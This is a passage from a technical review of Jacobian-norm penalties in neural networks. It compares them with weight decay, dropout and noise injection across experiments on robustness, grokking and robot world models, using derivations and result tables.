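In 2014, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed penalising the full Jacobian as a defence against adversarial attacks. They considered this too computationally demanding, so they penalised each layer's Jacobian separately. The layer-wise penalty is stricter, because the layers' Jacobians can be large while their product, the full Jacobian, is small. Suppose the first layer has the Jacobian (10, 0)ᵀ and the second has (0, 10). The product is zero, so the network doesn't respond to its input, but each layer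 adds 100 to the layer-wise penalty. Hoffman and colleagues cite later papers in which layer-wise penalties reduced accuracy on clean data and improved robustness only marginally.

By 2017, two groups had penalised the full Jacobian. Sokolić and colleagues, in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, computed it one output at a time, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. For tasks with many classes, they used a layer-wise penalty instead. Varga and colleagues used random projections, as the 2019 algorithm does. Both groups studied generalisation, and neither fully explored noise or adversarial attacks.

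### Accuracy on clean images

In 2019, Hoffman and colleagues compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout. They used a small tanh network for MNIST and a larger ReLU network for CIFAR10, with λ = 0.01 for both. The norms in the table are not squared and are averaged over test images.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
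| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty lowered the norm about thirtyfold on both MNIST and CIFAR10. Accuracy hardly changed on MNIST but fell by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR10, well outside the error margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Dropout gave the highest norm on CIFAR10 and also the highest accuracy. Weight decay alone reduced the norm sevenfold on MNIST and fourfold on CIFAR10 with almost no loss of accuracy, so it's worth trying first.

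The loss of accuracy on CIFAR10 may be partly due to the choice of λ, which Hoffman and colleagues carried over from MNIST without tuning. Because they scaled the pixels of the two datasets differently, the penalty was effectively 2.6 times as strong on CIFAR10. With pixels on a 0 to 1 scale, their λ = 0.01 is equivalent to 0.00095 for MNIST and 0.0025 for CIFAR10.

The penalty did little for accuracy when training images were scarce. With 30 MNIST images per class, it raised accuracy from 90.4% to 91.3%, and with one image per class it made no difference. Combining all three methods raised accuracy to 92.7% with 30 images per class. Not every set-up therefore shows a gain as large as the 3.8 points that Wu and Li got with 1,000 images, described in the previous section.

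Hoffman and colleagues also tested their MNIST networks on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The penalty alone raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, a gain within the error margins. Weight decay alone reached 83.3%, and the three methods together reached 85.7%.

### Accuracy under noise and attack

Hoffman and colleagues tested robustness to white noise by adding Gaussian noise to the test images and clipping the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the penalty preserved accuracy better than weight decay or dropout. Shrinking the logits alone could not have had this effect, so at least part of the fall in the norm was a real gain in robustness. Clipping reduces the noise below its nominal σ. At a black pixel, it removes all the negative noise values, which halves the noise's mean square and brightens the pixel by 0.4σ on average.

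The penalty also helped against white noise on CIFAR10, but it did not visibly help on ImageNet, where Hoffman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 once at each of four strengths from λ = 0 to 0.001. They suggest that the network was already robust to such noise without the penalty. Another possible reason is that the noise was too strong for the linear approximation. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the first-order formula failed for ImageNet encoders even when the noise was well under one grey level, and lowering the slope at the clean image need not change the response to much larger noise.

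The adversarial tests used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the network's answer. On MNIST, the penalty alone gave better results than adversarial training against both attacks. But the adversarial training was weak, with single-step changes of at most 2.55 grey levels per pixel, while projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 32.

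On ImageNet, the penalty improved resistance to both attacks, even though it made no visible difference to resistance to white noise. When Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training on CIFAR10, the results were good against Carlini–Wagner but mixed against strong projected gradient descent. They suspect that the simpler attack overestimates the distance to the nearest error. All these tests predate AutoAttack, and the re-tests of other defences described earlier are a reason to repeat the penalty's tests with stronger attacks.

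Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty can typically double the distance to an error without much loss of clean accuracy. On MNIST, the norm fell by a larger factor, nearly four, from 4.6 with weight decay to 1.2 with all three methods. If the margins had not changed, the linear estimate of the distance would have grown by about the same factor. Smaller logits probably account for some of the fall, though the comparison is rough.

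### Choosing λ

Hoffman and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for small images and at most 0.001 for ImageNet, while Walker and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 1 on other tasks. These values are only a starting point, because the effect of λ depends on the input units, the outputs and whether the formula includes the factor ½. With the usual MNIST normalisation, for example, λ must be about ten times larger than with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 to have the same effect.

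A practical search starts with λ = 0 and then tries values about three times apart, from 0.0001 to 1. For each trained network, four quantities on held-out validation images are worth plotting against λ:

- accuracy on clean images
- accuracy with noise at the level expected in use
- the root-mean-square Jacobian norm
- the median ratio of the norm to the margin, over correctly classified images

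The last curve distinguishes the two ways of lowering the norm. While the ratio falls, the network is becoming less sensitive relative to its margins. Once the ratio levels off and the norm keeps falling, a stronger penalty is mostly shrinking the logits. The best λ is usually the one that gives the highest accuracy on noisy inputs while keeping clean accuracy acceptable. Hoffman and colleagues chose their λ similarly, using clean accuracy and robustness to white noise.

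When λ is too large, the logits shrink first and the predicted probabilities become less confident. This alone does not make the classifications worse, and multiplying the logits by a constant after training can restore the confidence. Next, training accuracy falls because the penalty keeps the slopes too small to separate similar images. In the extreme case, the logits are almost the same for every input. With C equally common classes, the cross-entropy loss is then close to log C (2.3 for ten classes), and accuracy is close to chance.

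A network needs some slope to classify anything. In a ReLU network without biases, the output at the input x is J(x)x, so a margin of m requires a Jacobian norm of at least m / (√2 · ‖x‖). A normalised MNIST image typically has length 28, so a margin of 10 requires a norm of at least 0.25. Biases can lower the required norm by supplying part of the margin without any slope, but weight decay limits how much they can supply.

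Walker and colleagues use this argument to warn against driving the Jacobian to zero. They tested it on 1,000 MNIST images, combining the penalty with adversarial training and weight decay. With a weak penalty, the Jacobian norm rose during training. Only a very strong penalty brought it to zero, and accuracy on held-out images then dropped severely. The experiment is more convincing than the argument, because the argument limits the size of the margin but not its sign, and a small positive margin still gives a correct answer.

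### Faster generalisation after memorisation

Some networks fit their training data quickly but start to do well on test data only much later, a pattern known as grokking. Walker and colleagues used a Jacobian penalty, which they call GrokAlign, to shorten this delay. They counted how many passes through the training data each network needed to reach a set level of performance, and averaged the counts over ten random starts.

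| Task | Without penalty | With penalty | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among 40,000 | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Parity of three bits among 40 | 2,000 | 101 | 19.8 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
| MNIST, squared-error loss | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |

The gain was statistically significant on all five tasks. Two other methods for speeding up grokking were less consistent. One of them, OrthoGrad, was eight times faster than ordinary training on the parity task but never reached the target on modular addition or MNIST with squared error.

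These figures are in passes through the data, not computing time. If the penalty makes each step take 1.3 to 2 times as long, as in Hoffman and colleagues' experiments, the gains on XOR and modular addition are small or disappear, while those on parity and MNIST remain.

Walker and colleagues also trained the MNIST networks on only 1,024 images and multiplied all the initial weights by 4, a known way to produce grokking. With three hidden layers and no biases, the scaling makes the initial Jacobian norm 4⁴ = 256 times larger. Much of the penalty's benefit may come from quickly undoing this scaling, so we can't expect a sixfold speed-up for a network with ordinary initial weights.

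### Penalising other matrix norms

The choice of norm determines which singular values training reduces. Suppose J has singular values 3 and 1. Half the squared Frobenius norm has a derivative of 3 with respect to the first and 1 with respect to the second, so the penalty reduces both in proportion to their size. For half the squared spectral norm, the derivatives are 3 and 0, so only the largest singular value shrinks. The nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, has a derivative of 1 with respect to each, so it can push small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank.

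Walker and colleagues compared the Frobenius penalty with a nuclear-norm penalty on MNIST. To avoid computing singular values for the nuclear norm, they split the network into two parts and penalised the squared Frobenius norm of each part's Jacobian, which has a minimum equivalent to that of the nuclear-norm penalty. They also tried penalising only the wasted sensitivity, meaning sensitivity to changes at right angles to the input. The plain Frobenius penalty with one projection worked best for both robustness and aligning the Jacobian's rows with the input.

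Tsyganov and colleagues compared four norms of the Jacobian on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Their Jacobian has one row for each input coordinate. One norm was the infinity norm, the largest sum of absolute entries in a row. Another was the length of the longest row, which corresponds to the pixel value that affects the logits most. The table gives averages over three runs, with attacks that change each pixel by at most two grey levels.

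| Penalised norm | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Two-step attack | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 24.4% | 11.7% | 32.0 |
| Frobenius | 75.7% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 31.6 |
| Spectral | 75.7% | 23.3% | 11.3% | 32.0 |
| Infinity | 75.8% | 23.7% | 11.1% | 30.7 |
| Longest row | 77.3% | 26.9% | 14.5% | 18.3 |

The Frobenius penalty made little difference here, while the longest-row penalty improved every accuracy figure. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of slightly larger photographs, the longest-row penalty again had the highest clean accuracy, at 59.6%, compared with 58.6% for the Frobenius penalty and 57.8% for no penalty. These differences are close to the variation between runs.

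This isn't strong evidence against the Frobenius norm. The paper's list of training settings for these networks doesn't include λ, and the results include the stable rank but not the norm, so the Frobenius penalty may have been too weak to lower the norm much. The longest-row penalty also used five Jacobian products per step, while the Frobenius penalty used one. Attacks with one or two steps are too weak to establish robustness. At a fixed Frobenius norm, a lower stable rank means a larger worst-case response, although Tsyganov and colleagues count it as an improvement.

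They also found that applying the longest-row penalty only once every 50 steps still raised accuracy by up to one percentage point and barely slowed training. The same schedule should work for a Frobenius penalty, although λ may need to be larger to make up for the skipped steps.

### A floor under the sensitivity

In some networks, too little sensitivity is a problem. Yu and colleagues study models that help robots plan by predicting the result of each possible control command. Each model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the command. If the prediction hardly depends on the command, the model predicts nearly the same result for a dangerous command as for a safe one.

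In one example, a simulated vehicle had to steer around an obstacle. The training data contained only drives without collisions, so steering varied little near the obstacle. The model learned to respond weakly to steering there, although the same steering command turns the vehicle equally fast everywhere. As a result, software meant to reject unfamiliar situations accepted steering commands absent from the training data, because their predicted results resembled that data.

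To prevent this, Yu and colleagues penalise a norm that is too low. Their penalty is

max(0, g − ‖J_u‖_F²),

where J_u contains only the derivatives with respect to the command and g is the floor. The penalty is zero whenever the squared norm is above g, so it gives no incentive to raise the sensitivity without limit. They apply it only to the training examples that most resemble other examples, 30% of the total in the steering task. Elsewhere the model has little data from which to learn the right response, and forcing it to respond strongly could make its predictions worse.

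When steering was random and a filter replaced suspicious commands, the floor raised the share of safe simulated drives from 60% to 80% with one type of filter and from 91% to 96% with another. On a real robot, the success rate over 50 trials rose from 90% to 100% for the most successful filter and from 15% to 75% for the least successful. In a task where a robot arm pulls a block out of a stack, the failure rate fell from 19.6% to 15.0%.

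A floor on the Frobenius norm doesn't guarantee a response to every command, since one large singular value can satisfy it alone. Random projections also cause a bias that an ordinary Jacobian penalty doesn't have. In the steering task, g is 8 and each estimate averages five random projections. When the true squared norm is exactly 8, the penalty should be zero, but some estimates fall below 8 by chance and the average penalty is about 2, so training keeps increasing the norm after it reaches the floor. Steering is a single number, so J_u has one column, and one Jacobian-vector product would give its norm exactly.

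A model may need low sensitivity to camera noise and high sensitivity to commands. Penalizing the full Jacobian would reduce both. It's better to split the Jacobian by input type, penalizing the norm of the image columns as usual and keeping the norm of the command columns above a minimum.

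## Training with noisy inputs instead of a penalty

Noise injection is an older and simpler way to make a network less sensitive to its input. At each training step, the code adds random noise to every input, leaves the targets unchanged and minimises the ordinary loss, without computing input derivatives. One can also add noise to only some inputs, such as a robot's camera images but not its commands. The noise has to be fresh each time, because a network that sees the same noisy copies repeatedly can memorise them.

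### The linear case

For a linear model with squared error, noise injection is exactly the same as a penalty. Take f(x) = wx with target t, and add noise δ with mean zero and variance σ² that is independent of both. Then

E(w(x + δ) − t)² = E(wx − t)² + σ²w².

The right-hand side is the loss of ridge regression, which adds λw² to the squared error, with λ = σ². This holds at any noise level, because a linear function has no curvature. The minimum is at

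w = E[xt] / (E[x²] + σ²).

If E[x²] and E[xt] are both 1, the best weight without noise is 1. With σ² = 0.25, noise injection and the ridge penalty both give a weight of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

With several inputs and noise covariance Σ, the added term is wᵀΣw. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) uses this relation to analyse other random changes to training data in linear models. The covariance of these changes determines the penalty, so the penalty may depend on the data.

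### Bishop's argument for networks

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extends the result to nonlinear networks. (Tikhonov regularisation penalises a function's squared derivatives.) Let the loss be ½‖f(x) − t‖², and let H_k be the Hessian of output k. For small noise,

f_k(x + δ) − t_k ≈ (f_k − t_k) + ∇f_k·δ + ½ δᵀH_kδ.

Squaring this and averaging over isotropic noise leaves two terms of order σ². The squared gradient term averages to σ²‖∇f_k‖². The product of the residual, f_k − t_k, with the curvature term averages to σ²(f_k − t_k) tr H_k. Adding up the outputs and halving gives

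noisy loss ≈ clean loss + (σ²/2) [‖J‖_F² + Σ_k (f_k − t_k) tr H_k].

Bishop credits this expansion to Webb. The first term in the bracket is the Jacobian penalty with λ = σ². The second term can be negative and has no lower bound, so the whole bracket would make a poor explicit penalty.

The paper's formula has an extra factor of ½ on the second term. A small example shows that the coefficient should be 1. For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with target 2, the exact average of the squared error under Gaussian noise is 1 + 2σ² + 3σ⁴. The gradient term contributes 4σ², so the second term must contribute −2σ², which is the residual (−1) times the second derivative (2) times σ². The misprint doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

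The second term is negligible at the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, minimising the squared error makes the output at x equal to the average target at x. Weak noise shifts that output by an amount proportional to σ². The average residual is then of order σ², and the second term, which already has a factor of σ², is of order σ⁴. Individual residuals can still be large. If half the examples at some input have target 0 and half have target 1, the output is 0.5 and the residuals of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel.

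The noisy loss and the penalised loss generally have slightly different minima, although Bishop concludes that the same network minimises both. The second term is tiny at the minimum, but its derivative isn't, so it still moves the minimum by an amount proportional to σ². Suppose x has a standard normal distribution, the target is x² and the model is ax² + b. With σ² = 0.1, noise injection gives a = 0.83 and b = 0.09, while the penalty with λ = 0.1 gives a = 0.83 and b = 0.17. Both methods flatten the curve by nearly the same amount, but the penalty raises it almost twice as far. Setting λ = σ² is therefore a good starting point for converting one method into the other, but the conversion is exact only for linear models.

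### What changes with cross-entropy

For a network with separate yes-or-no outputs y_k and cross-entropy loss, Bishop's argument gives the penalty

(σ²/2) Σ_k ‖∇y_k‖² / (y_k(1 − y_k)).

The penalty puts little weight on the logit gradients of confident outputs, even though the weights 1/(y_k(1 − y_k)) on the output gradients are largest for those outputs. Since ∇y_k is y_k(1 − y_k) times the gradient of the logit z_k, the sum equals Σ_k y_k(1 − y_k)‖∇z_k‖², and y_k(1 − y_k) is close to zero when y_k is near 0 or 1.

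Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, give the corresponding term for softmax. For noise on the inputs, it is

(σ²/2) tr(Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J),

where J is the logit Jacobian. The matrix inside the trace is the Fisher information matrix from earlier. Camuto and colleagues then simplify the term by keeping only the diagonal of diag(p) − ppᵀ. This can be a poor approximation for input noise. In a two-class network whose logits move by equal and opposite amounts, it gives half the correct value.

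With cross-entropy, noise injection therefore acts quite differently from a Jacobian penalty. In the same two-class network, at 99% confidence, weak noise penalizes the slope about 50 times less than the Jacobian penalty with λ = σ². At that confidence, doubling all the logits lowers the noise term, because p(1 − p) falls faster than the squared slope rises, but quadruples the Jacobian penalty.

Stronger noise makes the pressure greater than the formula implies. With p = 0.99, a logit-gap gradient of length 20, σ = 0.1 and linear logits, the formula gives a rise of 0.020 in the average loss. The true rise is 0.043, because the few noise vectors that change the network's answer greatly increase the loss.

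### Where the equivalence breaks down

Large noise is the most obvious problem. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, point out that averaging over Gaussian noise blurs the loss the way heat spreads through a material. A Taylor expansion describes this blurring well only if the network is smooth over the whole region the noise reaches, not just at the training points.

Some noise is large by design. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) uses impulse noise, which corrupts randomly chosen pixels, and interprets it through a second-order expansion as a kind of Jacobian penalty. If the noise turns pixels fully black or white, a single coordinate may change by its whole range. The average change is also not zero for most pixels, so the first-order term in the loss doesn't cancel. The expansion may still give a useful intuition,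 but a penalty strength calculated from it would not be reliable.

Finite data cause a different problem. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, show which function minimises the squared error when the training set is finite and the supply of noise is unlimited. It is a weighted average of the training targets,

f(x) = Σ_i K(x − x_i) t_i / Σ_i K(x − x_i),

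where K is the probability density of the noise. Statisticians call this Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression. The result holds at any noise level.

For two training points, x = 0 with target 0 and x = 1 with target 1, the ideal function under Gaussian noise has a slope of 1/(4σ²) halfway between them. At σ = 0.1 the slope is 25, and the function is nearly flat around each point, so weak noise doesn't by itself produce a smooth curve between distant training points. Increasing σ to 0.5 reduces the slope to 1 but moves the outputs at the training points to 0.12 and 0.88, away from their targets. A real network usually doesn't reach this ideal function, and its own tendency towards smooth functions shapes its output between the training points.

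Koistinen and Holmstrom tested noise injection on a two-class problem with four inputs, where the lowest possible error rate was 11.6%. Noise cut a small network's error rate from 28.1% to 18.9% with 44 training examples, and from 21.0% to 14.5% with 176. They chose the noise level by cross-validation and warned against choosing it blindly.

The argument also assumes that the network is large enough to match the average target and is trained long enough to do so. Otherwise, the residuals don't cancel and the curvature term remains. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) therefore states the equivalence for networks that fit their training data.

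*Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) makes a similar point about decoders that turn brain recordings into speech. Adding mixtures of physiological artifacts to the recordings gives a Jacobian penalty weighted by the artifacts' covariance. The paper says that the curvature term vanishes if the decoder is locally linear in the directions of the noise or if the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the approximation should improve late in training. For cross-entropy, local linearity is a safer condition than a small gradient. With two classes, the penalty and the curvature term both contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so they shrink together as confidence rises and neither becomes negligible relative to the other.

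### Early comparisons of noise and penalty

*Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) compared the two methods on handwritten digits. It used fully connected tanh networks, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1 gave the best results. The table shows test errors. "Binary MNIST" has the same digits in pure black and white.

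| Training | MNIST | Binary MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

Noise and the penalty performed almost equally well, as the theory suggests. On MNIST they differed by two images out of 10,000. Combining them gave the best results on all three datasets, but the lead over the penalty alone was only 12 images on MNIST and about five on USPS. The two MNIST columns also aren't independent evidence. With ReLU units, noise helped less than the penalty. These are small networks from the early years of deep learning, so the results are more useful for checking the theory than for guiding current practice.

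Camuto and colleagues compared the two methods more closely, training some networks with noise added to the input and every hidden layer, and others with the explicit penalty derived from that noise. On photographs of house numbers, the two kinds of network had similar test losses throughout training. The penalty leaves out part of the noise's effect, but that part was smaller than the penalty itself at initialisation and over the first 100 training steps. Noise in every layer reduced the entries of the input Jacobian more than noise on the inputs alone did.

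### A penalty at noisy inputs

A penalty at the training points alone can miss the isolated bumps described earlier. To reduce this problem, Rifai and colleagues propose computing the Jacobian penalty at x + δ and the ordinary loss at x. For a smooth function with one output,

E‖∇f(x + δ)‖² ≈ ‖∇f‖² + σ² [‖H‖_F² + ∇f·∇(tr H)].

The extra ‖H‖_F² penalises curvature without the need to compute any second derivatives of f with respect to the input. (The paper has a coefficient of 2 on this term, but it should be 1. For f(x) = x², the slope at a noisy input is 2(x + δ), whose mean square is 4x² + 4σ², and ‖H‖_F² is 4.)

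Ordinary noise injection also penalises curvature, with a weight proportional to σ⁴. Applying the Jacobian penalty at noisy inputs makes this weight proportional to λσ², so increasing λ strengthens the curvature penalty without changing the noise level. The method also works with ReLU networks, because the noise moves some inputs into neighbouring linear regions. It takes about as much computation as applying the penalty at clean inputs.

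One can also set the strength of noise injection separately from the noise level by adding τ times the loss at a noisy input to the clean loss. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, did this for image generators that work by removing noise. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. Adding the extra term with τ = 0.1 reduced the distance from 59.8 to 56.1, but τ = 1 made the generator worse than it was without the term.

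In the same experiments, an extra term that increased sensitivity along the direction of the network's error lowered the distance further, to 54.4, and using both terms lowered it to 52.4. These networks evidently did better with high sensitivity in some directions and low sensitivity in the rest than with a uniform reduction.

### Penalising the output difference

A third option is to penalise the change in the output directly:

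L + (λ/2) · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² / σ².

The penalty uses the finite-difference estimate of the squared norm described earlier, so at larger σ it measures the network's actual response to noise instead of the slope.

Its relation to noise injection is exact for squared error. At any noise level,

½E‖f(x + δ) − t‖² = ½‖f(x) − t‖² + (f(x) − t)·E[f(x + δ) − f(x)] + ½E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖².

When the network fits the target, the middle term is zero and noise injection penalises exactly the mean squared output change. This result doesn't require a Taylor expansion. The output-difference penalty keeps the last term and drops the middle one throughout training. It also works on unlabelled inputs because it doesn't contain t. Its λ and σ can be set separately.

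In *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, a paper on stable neural dynamics, Janvier and Meunier (2026) connect this kind of loss to the Jacobian norm. They treat the average unsquared output difference as the Frobenius norm, but this gives too low a value because the root is taken before averaging. The average squared difference is what equals the squared norm.

Their networks predict how fast a physical system changes, and a solver adds up the changes over many steps, so an error at one step affects all later steps. If the network's Lipschitz constant is c, their bound on the accumulated error after time T is proportional to (e^(cT) − 1)/c. At T = 5, lowering c from 2 to 1 makes the bound about 75 times smaller, which is a good reason to limit sensitivity.

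Janvier and Meunier tested a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm, estimated from ten random directions, rather than on the output difference, and the results were mixed. On a rotating rigid body, it was the worst of the methods they compared. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic system, it helped but wasn't the best. Losses that matched how the true system's velocity changes along its path did better on both. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) gives the likely reason: the learned Jacobian should be close to the true one, and penalizing its norm alone can lead to trivial solutions. The same objection applies to noise injection and to penalties on output differences whenever the correct output changes quickly with the input.

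### Choosing between them

| Method | Extra computation | Needs labels | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | almost none | yes | loss at the chosen noise level |
| Output-difference penalty | a second pass through the network | no | output change at the chosen noise level |
| Jacobian penalty | a derivative of a derivative | no | slope at the clean inputs |

If labels are available and the noise the network will encounter in use is known, noise injection is the natural first choice. It lowers the loss under that noise and adds almost no training time, while the Jacobian penalty can make training take up to twice as long. Noise injection also handles noise that is correlated or depends on the image, as long as the code can generate it.

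Noise injection is less suitable when the noise is very weak, because its regularizing effect is tied to σ². With squared error, σ = 0.01 corresponds to λ = 0.0001, which may be too small to have a visible effect. A Jacobian penalty can have any strength, and suits smooth networks and cases where the norm itself is the target. The output-difference penalty is a reasonable compromise when the noise is moderate and many inputs have no labels, or when the software can't easily differentiate twice. Rounding errors affect this penalty at very small σ, as they do any finite difference.

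For photographs, the noise level is often enough to decide between a penalty and noisy inputs. A lower slope at the clean image is weak evidence of a smaller response to noise of 10 or 20 grey levels. Training with noise of that size acts directly on the network's response to it.

ReLU networks give another reason to prefer real noise. In the two-unit network from earlier, the second unit is inactive at x = (2, −0.5), so its outgoing weights of 10 and −10 don't appear in the Jacobian. A Jacobian penalty at that clean input therefore gives them zero gradient, however large λ is. Noise with σ = 1 often switches the unit on. The derivative of the mean squared output change with respect to the weight of 10 is then 4.2, so training on the output difference shrinks that weight. If the unit had a bias, training with noise would also lower it, so the unit would switch on less often. The Jacobian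 penalty never directly changes the biases of a ReLU network.

At σ = 0.1, noise almost never activates the second unit, so training with it would also have almost no effect on those weights. The clean penalty can still change them through other training inputs at which the unit is active. The methods differ most for units that are inactive at most of the training inputs but close enough to their thresholds for the noise to activate them.
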